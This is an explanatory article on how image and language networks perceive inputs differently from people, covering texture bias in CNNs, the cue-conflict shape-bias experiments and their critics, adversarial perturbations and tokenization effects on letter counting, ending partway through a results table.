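# How neural networks and people perceive differently: texture bias, adversarial examples and tokenization

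## How inputs reach a network, and three ways its perception can differ

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer. Networks now match people on many recognition and reading tasks, but they can reach the same answers using different properties of the input than people do. Researchers have studied this closely in three cases, two with pictures and one with text.

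Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put the texture of elephant skin on a photograph of a cat. People still answered "cat", but a standard image network answered "Indian elephant". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store. The two versions look identical to a person, but the network GoogLeNet gave them different labels. Rabe, Clymo and Dong recount in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) that even the largest language models, the networks behind chat assistants, used to count two r's in "strawberry", which has three. Many later models get that question right, but Rabe and colleagues reported in January 2026 that recent ones still made mistakes on small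 variants of it.

In these comparisons, a network "perceives" a property of its input if changing that property changes the network's answer. Using the word this way does not imply that the network has or lacks experience.

### From a picture to a list of probabilities

A digital image is an array of numbers. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes its size as H × W × C, for height, width and number of colour channels. A colour image has three channels, so each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. AlexNet, the image network presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so each image contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Written out in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector, a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

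Two pictures are close together in that space if their numbers differ little, but this closeness is a poor guide to how alike they look. Shifting a photograph of a gravel path one pixel to the left changes most of its 150,528 numbers, yet a person would struggle to tell the shifted picture from the original.

Preprocessing can remove part of a photograph before it reaches the network. Krizhevsky and colleagues shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, then kept only the central square, so a bird at the far edge of a wide landscape was not in the input.

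A classifier is a function from the list of pixel values to a list of probabilities, one for each class. In slides on AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues write the function as p(label | an input image), the probability of a label given an image. AlexNet has 1,000 classes, which come from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs with labels by human workers. The network computes a score z for each class, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

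p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000)]

The results are all positive and sum to 1. For the elephant-skinned cat, the network (ResNet-50, a later design with the same 1,000 classes) gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur), and 9.6% to black swan. The other 997 classes, including every breed of cat, shared about a tenth of a percent.

Layers of simple units turn the pixels into scores. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. In AlexNet, it then passes on the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. AlexNet has about 60 million adjustable weights, spread across eight layers.

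Training sets the weights. They start out random. The training program runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network (128 at a time for AlexNet) and measures the error L, which is large when the network has given the correct labels a low probability. It then computes the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which L would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. In its plainest form, each step is

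w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

where w is a weight and α sets the length of the step. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million pictures again and again for five or six days. The same calculus also works on the input. With the weights held fixed, the gradient shows which pixel changes would raise the error fastest, and most methods for making adversarial perturbations start there.

The error L depends only on the network's output probabilities. If one adjustment makes the network more sensitive to fur and another makes it more sensitive to ears, and both raise the probability of "cat" equally, training does not favor either one.

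### Convolutional networks, transformers and embeddings

The way a network's layers are connected affects which properties it picks up easily. A convolutional network (CNN), such as AlexNet, GoogLeNet or ResNet-50, applies the same small filters at every position of the picture. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 × 11 pixels, applied every four pixels across the image. Later layers combine the results over wider and wider areas. The design is based on the assumptions that image statistics are much the same everywhere in the frame and that pixels depend mostly on their neighbours. Krizhevsky and colleagues called these assumptions "mostly correct".

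The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), has far fewer assumptions about images built in than a CNN. It cuts the picture into square patches of, for instance, 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224 × 224 picture. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position, and can combine information from any of the patches from the first layer onwards. The position codes don't indicate which patches are neighbours at the start of training, so the network has to learn this. The vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but it matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million.

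The list of numbers for a patch is called an embedding. Models also use embeddings for whole images and for text, and training gives items with similar roles similar embeddings. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how text becomes embeddings. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The model then looks up an embedding for that number. These vocabulary numbers are arbitrary. "Cat" might be 5847 and "dog" 8392, and only their embeddings reflect what the two words have in common.

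Vision-language models combine both kinds of input. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained one such model, CLIP, on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. Training moves each picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its own text and further from those of the other texts in the batch. To classify a picture, CLIP embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the one nearest to the picture's embedding, so it needs no fixed list of classes. On ImageNet it equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. According to Vo, a chat model that accepts pictures has three parts: an encoder that turns the picture into embeddings, a language model, and a connection that lets the language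 model use those embeddings.

### Why equal accuracy leaves the method open

A cue is a property of the input, such as an object's outline, surface pattern or colour. A feature is a quantity that a network computes from the input and uses to produce its answer. Geirhos and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote because the literature uses the terms loosely. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, write "input features" when they mean pixel values. The distinction matters because a network can lack a feature for a cue in a picture, or have a feature that matches no cue anyone has named.

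Suppose a parcel depot trains a network on photographs of stickers. Parcels for the north always carry a red disc, and parcels for the south a blue square. The trained network sorts new stickers of both kinds without a mistake. Then the printer runs out of red ink, and the discs come out blue.

| Sticker | Answer if the network learned colour | Answer if the network learned shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red disc | North | North |
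| Blue square | South | South |
| Blue disc | South | North |
| Red square | North | South |

The rules give different answers only in the bottom two rows, and neither of those stickers occurs in the training data, so a million more photographs of red discs and blue squares would not help distinguish the rules. Other rules would have done equally well, such as measuring the coloured area, since a disc covers about 79% of the area of a square of the same width.

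Testing the network on the missing combinations solves this problem. The tester scores it on all four stickers twice, once with colour as the right answer and once with shape. A network that follows colour gets four out of four when colour is the right answer and two out of four, which is chance, when shape is. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this as the general way to find out which cue a model has learned.

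In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained a plain layered network, a CNN and a vision transformer on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation always agreed. They trained each network ten times, starting from different random weights. When answers were scored by colour, all three networks were nearly 100% correct. When answers were scored by the other cues, the plain network and the vision transformer performed at chance, while the CNN had picked up a little of those cues. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour cues with a short description because far more settings of the weights implement them.

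Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age agreed, and the networks relied most on ethnicity. But none of these cues, nor any preference among them, fully explained the networks' perfect score on faces where the cues agreed. They suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled. The method can detect reliance only on labelled cues.

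The order of a network's training examples also seems to matter. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks trained early on with a texture that strongly predicted the correct answer did well on test pictures where that link held, but often failed when the experimenters suppressed the texture or set it against the answer. Early training with a visible but less predictive texture did less damage, though further training on pictures with a predictive texture quickly undid this benefit.

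*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. It turned out that they were smelling the paint. The paper uses the story to argue against the "same strategy assumption", the tacit belief that human-like performance implies a human-like method. It adapts a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result just as well. The rule is a sensible caution, but it isn't evidence about any particular network. A network that could have used a shortcut may still have learned the shape, and a test that separates the two is needed to find out which it did.

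### Weighing, sensitivity and missing information

A person and a network may answer differently because they weigh cues differently, because one responds to smaller differences than the other, or because they have been given different information. These causes have different implications for whether models act on hidden features, meaning features that people do not share or cannot detect.

People can see both the outline and the skin of the elephant-skinned cat. A network that goes by the skin weighs the two cues differently from people, but it uses nothing they can't see. Whether CNNs really do favour texture is disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the "texture" in such images also carries colour and bits of outline, and takes up more of the picture. Even a visible cue can go unnoticed for a long time. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network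 that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia. Anyone could have seen the token, but a doctor would not look there for pneumonia.

Adversarial perturbations reveal a difference in sensitivity between networks and people. The person is shown the same altered pixels, but the change is too slight to affect their answer. This makes the perturbation a much better candidate for a feature that people cannot detect, and there are two interpretations of it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village, a façade that is convincing on natural pictures but fails on others. On this view, the perturbation exposes a defect. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the invisible changes alter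 patterns that do predict the class, so the network is detecting real information in the pictures that people miss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a perturbation made against one network could also mislead another trained on different pictures. This rules out a quirk of one network's training run, but it does not show that the pattern carries information about the class, because two networks of similar design can share a defect. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats this vulnerability as general among CNNs.

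When a language model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", it lacks information that a person has. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, receives the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", each as a single number, so the ten letters are not in its input. A wrong count therefore gives no reason to suspect a hidden feature, because a person given three code numbers would also have trouble counting the letters.

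A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled from its training text, though Rabe and colleagues say this is an inefficient way to learn it. The evidence on how much tokenization explains errors in counting characters is mixed. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models with publicly available weights to count the characters in English words. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more, though words with more tokens also tend to be longer and so harder to count. *CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting a given letter depended more on how many times the letter appeared in the word than on how the tokenizer had split the word.

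Tokenization also creates differences that a reader wouldn't notice. Putting a comma directly before "strawberry" changes GPT-4's first token from "str" to ",str", which has a different number and a different embedding. Rabe and colleagues counted 22 distinct tokens across 16 versions of the word that differed only in capitals, spaces and punctuation. The model has to learn that these are all the same word, which is obvious to a person.

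## The shape-and-texture experiment and its results since 2019

The elephant-skinned cat is one of 1,280 pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made to test how CNNs recognise objects. Their paper went online in 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2019. At the time, many researchers thought that CNNs combined edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole shapes. Other results suggested that they relied on texture. CNNs did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no surface texture, and they could still classify pictures that kept their texture but lost their overall shape.

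Geirhos and colleagues first tested recognition with visual cues removed. People and four networks trained on ImageNet recognised almost all of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and did equally well when the photographs were grey. The networks did far worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on drawings of the objects' edges. The networks may have done worse because they relied on texture, but their training had also included no silhouettes or edge drawings, and CNNs tend to do badly on pictures unlike their training data. To separate these explanations, the experimenters needed more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

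### Making and scoring the pictures

They used style transfer, a method that takes the content of one picture and the style of another. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until a trained network responds to it in two ways. The network's features must match those of the content picture position by position, which preserves the outline of the cat. They must also occur together as often as they do in the style picture. The program measures this with a table called a Gram matrix, whose entry for features i and j is

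G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

where F_i(p) is the strength of feature i at position p. The sum runs over all positions, so it no longer matters where anything was. The elephant's wrinkles carry over and its outline mostly does not.

The content came from the 160 object photographs, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, elephant, clock, knife and truck. The style came from 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals these were patches of skin or fur, and for man-made things they often showed many copies of the object, such as a mass of bottles. The experiment used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairs, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose paper *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* disputes that the method separates shape from texture cleanly. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so a network that missed the cat under the elephant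 skin had recognised the same cat in the original photograph.

In a laboratory, participants looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then a picture for 200 milliseconds, then visual noise for 200 milliseconds. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, since the networks pass signals in one direction only. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture. Across all nine experiments, 97 people gave 48,560 responses. The networks saw the same pictures, and the experimenters mapped each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to one of the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

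The score is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that name the shape's category and n_texture the number that name the texture's. In 80 of the pictures both cues come from the same category, and these don't count, which leaves 1,200. Suppose a network names the shape in 270 of them, the texture in 630 and something else in 300. Its shape bias is 270 / (270 + 630) = 30%. The 300 other answers drop out.

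| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and these scores describe that generation.

### Why texture is enough for ImageNet

A network doesn't need to learn shapes if surface textures already predict the labels, and on ImageNet they largely do. The evidence comes from BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that each of its features depends on one small patch of the picture. In the most restricted version, the patch is 9 × 9 pixels, about a sixth of a percent of the picture. Such a network can detect fur or feathers in a patch but cannot use the distance between an ear and a tail.

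Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets on ImageNet and on a new collection, Stylized-ImageNet, which they made by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. After repainting, surface texture can't be used to identify the class, but the overall shape usually survives. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five most probable. Each network was tested on the collection it was trained on.

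| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no added limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A network that can use only tiny patches scores 70% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 10% when trained and tested on versions repainted to make their surface textures uninformative. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses only 14 points in the same comparison, so its design can use larger structures when textures don't help. Learning also transferred much better in one direction than the other. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the repainted ones, while one trained on the repainted ones scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs.

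Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The training images were repainted with a different program from the one used to make the cue-conflict pictures, so it is less likely that the network had merely learned to ignore one program's quirks. The retrained network also did better than the standard network on almost every distortion in the study, including several kinds of noise and changes of contrast. The exception was blur, on which it did worse.

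After training on the repainted pictures alone, the network's first answer was right for 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, down from 76.1%. Training on both collections and then briefly on ImageNet alone raised this to 76.7% and improved a separate system for locating objects in pictures. Geirhos and colleagues credit the shape-based representation for the robustness. The experiment can't quite establish that, because repainting also exposes a network to an enormous variety of surfaces, which could help against noise whether or not the network uses shape.

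### Which shapes, and which part of the training

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, reached a related conclusion with a simpler method. They filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surfaces of others, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and showed the pictures to the network VGG-19. It gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's in 23 pictures. It favored the shape's label in the other 17, which included 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals.

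This preference for texture is much milder than VGG-16's in the table. VGG-19's first choice out of 1,000 classes was the shape in five pictures, the texture in four and something else in the rest. By the shape-bias formula that would be 5/9, or 56%, but nine pictures are far too few to compare with 1,200. It is clearer that the network did badly on these pictures overall. On average it ranked the correct shape 209th, while people named the shapes readily.

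Baker and colleagues then tested what kind of shape information the networks could use. When they disrupted the overall form of silhouettes but kept small stretches of outline intact, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they instead changed the fine detail of the outline and kept the overall form, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. So even when a network's answer matches the shape, it may be based on a few fragments of edge.

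The Stylized-ImageNet result suggested that the preference for texture comes more from training data than from the design of CNNs. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this directly in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of small copies of another letter, with either the large letter or the small one as the right answer. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

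They then looked for the part of ImageNet training that makes networks favour texture. One cause was cropping. Standard training shows the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, often containing a dog's fur but not its outline. Training on the central part instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining random changes to the pictures' appearance, known as augmentation, had a larger effect. Each row below adds one change to the row above.

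| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The first two changes did not lower accuracy, but going past 50% lowered it by several points. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over the same steps.

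The training objective, or the task the network learns, mattered less. Networks trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated were more shape-biased than networks trained to predict labels (32.3% against 21.9% for ResNet-50). SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of one photograph as the same, reached 37.0%. A network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, so SimCLR's score is not evidence that learning without labels is better for shape bias. Replacing convolution with a form of attention, the mechanism transformers use, made little difference.

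Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks contain information about shape. They trained a simple classifier to read the shape's category from AlexNet's internal activity as it processed cue-conflict pictures. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the texture's category and 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy for shape fell in AlexNet's last layers. The network has features for shape, but they have little influence on its answer.

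### Transformers, larger models and training with text

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs. So did networks trained on adversarial perturbations, and their shape bias rose with the amount of this training. None of the 52 models reached the human level. The results for the adversarially trained networks also weaken the case for a link between shape bias and robustness, because those with the highest shape bias were the least robust to noise and other random distortions. Rotating an image by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

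Increasing model size and training data together raised the score further. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer more than five times the size of the largest comparable one before it, and it scored 87%. A much smaller vision transformer trained on less data scored 42%. Because the two models differ in both size and data, the comparison does not separate the effects of each.

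Training with text also seems to reduce texture bias, but the size of the effect is hard to determine. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports that one CLIP model has a shape bias of 80% when each class name appears in a single phrase and 57% when the test averages over 80 phrases, even though the image network is the same in both cases. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), the highest shape bias for any CLIP model is only 46.4%, though the CLIP models still relied on texture less than models trained on labels.

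It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the transformer. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a significant shape bias even in CLIP models whose image network is a CNN. But *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that joint training with text raises the shape bias of transformers but not of CNNs. There is evidence that text itself contributes. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation* also reports that further training on ImageNet weakens CLIP's shape bias, unless that training keeps CLIP's original method of matching pictures to text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image networks shifted markedly from texture towards shape when language guided their training.

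### Classifiers made from image generators

The highest shape-bias scores so far come from text-to-image models, which were not trained to classify pictures. Models such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn to remove noise from a picture with the help of a caption. Jaini and colleagues used them as classifiers by adding noise to a test picture and having the model restore it once for each category, with captions such as "A bad photo of a cat" and "A bad photo of a clock". They counted the category whose restored picture was closest to the original as the model's answer. Imagen scored 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti, a generator of a different type, 92%. Individual people score between 92% and 99%.

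One explanation is that a model has to get the whole object right to draw it, while a classifier can rely on patches of surface. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found a more mundane explanation for Imagen. Before Imagen processes a picture, the test shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes most fine texture. Wolff and colleagues did the same to the input of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that classifies in the ordinary way, and its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Slightly blurring the pictures instead raised it to 96%, the human average. A standard ResNet-101 reached 80% with blur and no extra training.

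Wolff and colleagues argue that blur works because it imitates human vision. At an exposure of 200 milliseconds, people lose much of the fine detail, and the blur that worked best for the model matched this loss fairly well. If they are right, some of the 2019 gap between people and networks arose because the networks received detail that people in the experiment could not use, rather than because the two weighed cues differently. But shrinking the pictures cannot fully explain the generators' high scores. Jaini and colleagues used pictures of 512 × 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion and 256 × 256 for Parti, and both models still scored above 90%.

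Comparisons between generators and classifiers have another weakness, which is that the models also differ in design, size and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, held these fixed. They used networks that learn two things at once, following the identity

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

where x is a picture and y its label. The first term on the right rewards correct labels, as in an ordinary classifier. The second rewards the network for treating real pictures as probable, as a generator must. A single number α sets the balance, from 0 for labels only to 1 for pictures only.

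Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached about 70% in the best mixed networks. The score at α = 1 means little, because that network never learned the categories. So learning to model pictures raises shape bias when everything else stays the same, but these networks still relied on shape less than people do. The experiments were also far smaller than Imagen, and the networks worked on a compressed version of each picture.

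### Training that imitates the development of sight

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and degraded a network's training pictures to match. The network's "age" advanced by a few months with each pass through the training set, and the pictures became less blurred and more colourful. To imitate contrast sensitivity, the program split each picture into patterns from coarse to fine, deleted those too faint to see at the current age, and recombined the rest. The test pictures were always sharp.

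A ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million ordinary pictures had a shape bias of 34%. Training with the developmental schedule raised this to 90%, within the human range. That version was less accurate, but a milder schedule raised shape bias to 70% while accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.0%. Lu and colleagues call their 90% result the strongest reliance on shape yet reported, although Imagen's 99% is higher. Their result differs in that it required only an ordinary CNN and a modest amount of data.

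Earlier work of this kind had concentrated on blur. In this experiment, blur alone brought the score only to 41% and contrast alone to 73%, compared with 85% for all three changes together. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong patterns in a picture mostly carry the structure of objects while faint ones carry texture, so a threshold on contrast removes texture first. A network that saw the same degraded pictures in shuffled order ended up less shape-biased, consistent with the order effects in *Early Cue Precision*.

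Lu and colleagues added a test in which the arrangement of things in a scene forms a shape, as when buildings and trees together outline an animal. Their network identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of pictures. The standard ResNet-50 identified it in 8.7%, and one trained on repainted pictures in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. Two chat models of that period, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not do much better, at 15.2% and 21.2%, even though they were told to look for the shape.

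Another way to shift the score is to train a network to imitate one that works with edges. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that this brought an image network's score close to people's on the cue-conflict pictures. It cautiously describes the result as a shift of preference towards shape, which need not mean that the network relies less on texture.

### Chat models that accept pictures

Gavrikov and colleagues showed the cue-conflict pictures to vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 and asked "Which option best describes the image?", with a lettered list of the 16 categories. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When the models wrote a short description instead, most scores were similar, but one model's score fell to 38.2%.

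Either the image encoder or the language model could be responsible for these scores. Many of the models used an encoder from CLIP, which scores about 60% on its own. In eleven comparisons between a chat model and its own encoder, the shape bias differed significantly in only four, with the chat model scoring higher in two and lower in two. This suggests that most of the preference for shape comes from the encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues give the language model a larger role, because they found that the encoder passes on information about both shape and texture and the language model then tends to suppress one of them.

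Users can partly shift a vision-language model's preference between shape and texture by changing the prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Identify the primary shape in the image", and also had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts to shift the shape bias as far as possible. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape, and no prompt brought the model near the human shape bias of 96%.

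There seems to be no published shape-bias score for the chat models of 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026). The paper tested current open-weight models and people on seven other conflicts between cues. One test used pictures that combined the coarse pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail of another. Another used photographs of one object with the name of a different object written across them.

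| Observer | Followed coarse pattern, not fine detail | Followed pictured object, not written word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 88.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 93.4% |

The first column resembles the contrast between shape and texture but doesn't match it exactly, because fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as surfaces. People also tend to favor the coarse pattern more when a picture is small or far away, so viewing conditions may explain some of the gap. Still, the models' preferences differ from one another as well as from people's. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers that followed the object rather than the word ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%.

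Prompts had very uneven effects. The four models for which Gavrikov and colleagues give detailed results went by the written word at least 98.5% of the time when asked to, but none went by the coarse pattern more than 67.5% of the time when asked to do that. Gavrikov and colleagues traced several of these failures to the encoder, whose output contained little easily readable information about which object belonged to which cue. When they trained a few extra inputs to the encoder and left the rest of the model unchanged, they could get the model to make the intended choice between coarse and fine, or between foreground and background, 87% to 99% of the time.

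## Disputes over whether the texture bias is real

Critics of the cue-conflict experiment accept the answers that Geirhos and colleagues recorded but dispute how to interpret them. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raised three objections to the experiment's pictures and procedure in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Kim and colleagues repeated some of these objections in 2026 and added that the shape-bias formula does not show how well a network recognises either cue.

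### Objections to the pictures, the icons and the score

A good part of the measured texture bias depends on how much of the frame the texture fills. Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. Because a CNN combines evidence from all positions, this gives the texture an advantage over the shape, which occupies only part of the frame. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out along the silhouettes of other objects and put them on a white background. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these pictures, and 32 people still went by shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, later removed the background texture from the cue-conflict pictures and retested 86 models. Shape bias rose substantially, by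 about as much as training on repainted photographs raises it on the original pictures.

The texture pictures also contain shapes. The bottle texture, for example, was a picture of many bottles, each with its own outline. Geirhos and colleagues chose such pictures on purpose, because they define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and a mass of bottles fits that definition. But a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of one small bottle.

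To test whether shape and texture had been separated, Kim and colleagues ranked the categories by how well ImageNet-trained models recognised them in different kinds of picture. If style transfer preserves whole shapes, the shapes that models recognise well in repainted pictures should also be recognised well as silhouettes. Instead, the ranking for repainted pictures mainly followed the ranking for edge drawings. The ranking for textures was also related to the rankings for pure shapes, which suggests that the texture images contained some shape information.

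The objection to the human results is that participants clicked on icons that looked like silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match outlines. Geirhos and colleagues had tested two more groups of ten people, telling one to ignore texture and the other to ignore shape. The first group answered almost exactly like people given neutral instructions, and the second still showed a substantial shape bias. Shape is evidently hard for people to ignore, but all the groups used the same icons, so the control can't show how much the icons contributed to the bias.

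The objection about the score is that it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, though it recognises each cue ten times as often. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture, without becoming any better at shape. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of quantization, which stores a network's numbers with less precision to save memory. As they reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell but shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures rose. Losing precision is unlikely to make a network better at recognising shape, and on new pictures that Kim and colleagues made, the networks got worse at recognising both cues.

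The score also depends on which answers the tester allows. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, but only "cat" and "dog" are allowed, the tester records "cat". Kim and colleagues report that ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21% when all labels were allowed. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculating shape bias from these averages gives 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and pictures.

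### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring reliance instead of preference. A network prefers a cue if it follows that cue when two cues disagree. It relies on a cue if removing the cue lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The two can differ because a network may follow a conspicuous cue when cues disagree, even though it could classify pictures accurately without that cue.

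They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges fairly sharp.
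- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. The pictures appeared as briefly as in the 2019 experiment, but participants clicked either a "not clear" button or a category name in an alphabetical grid without icons. The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

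| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
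| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

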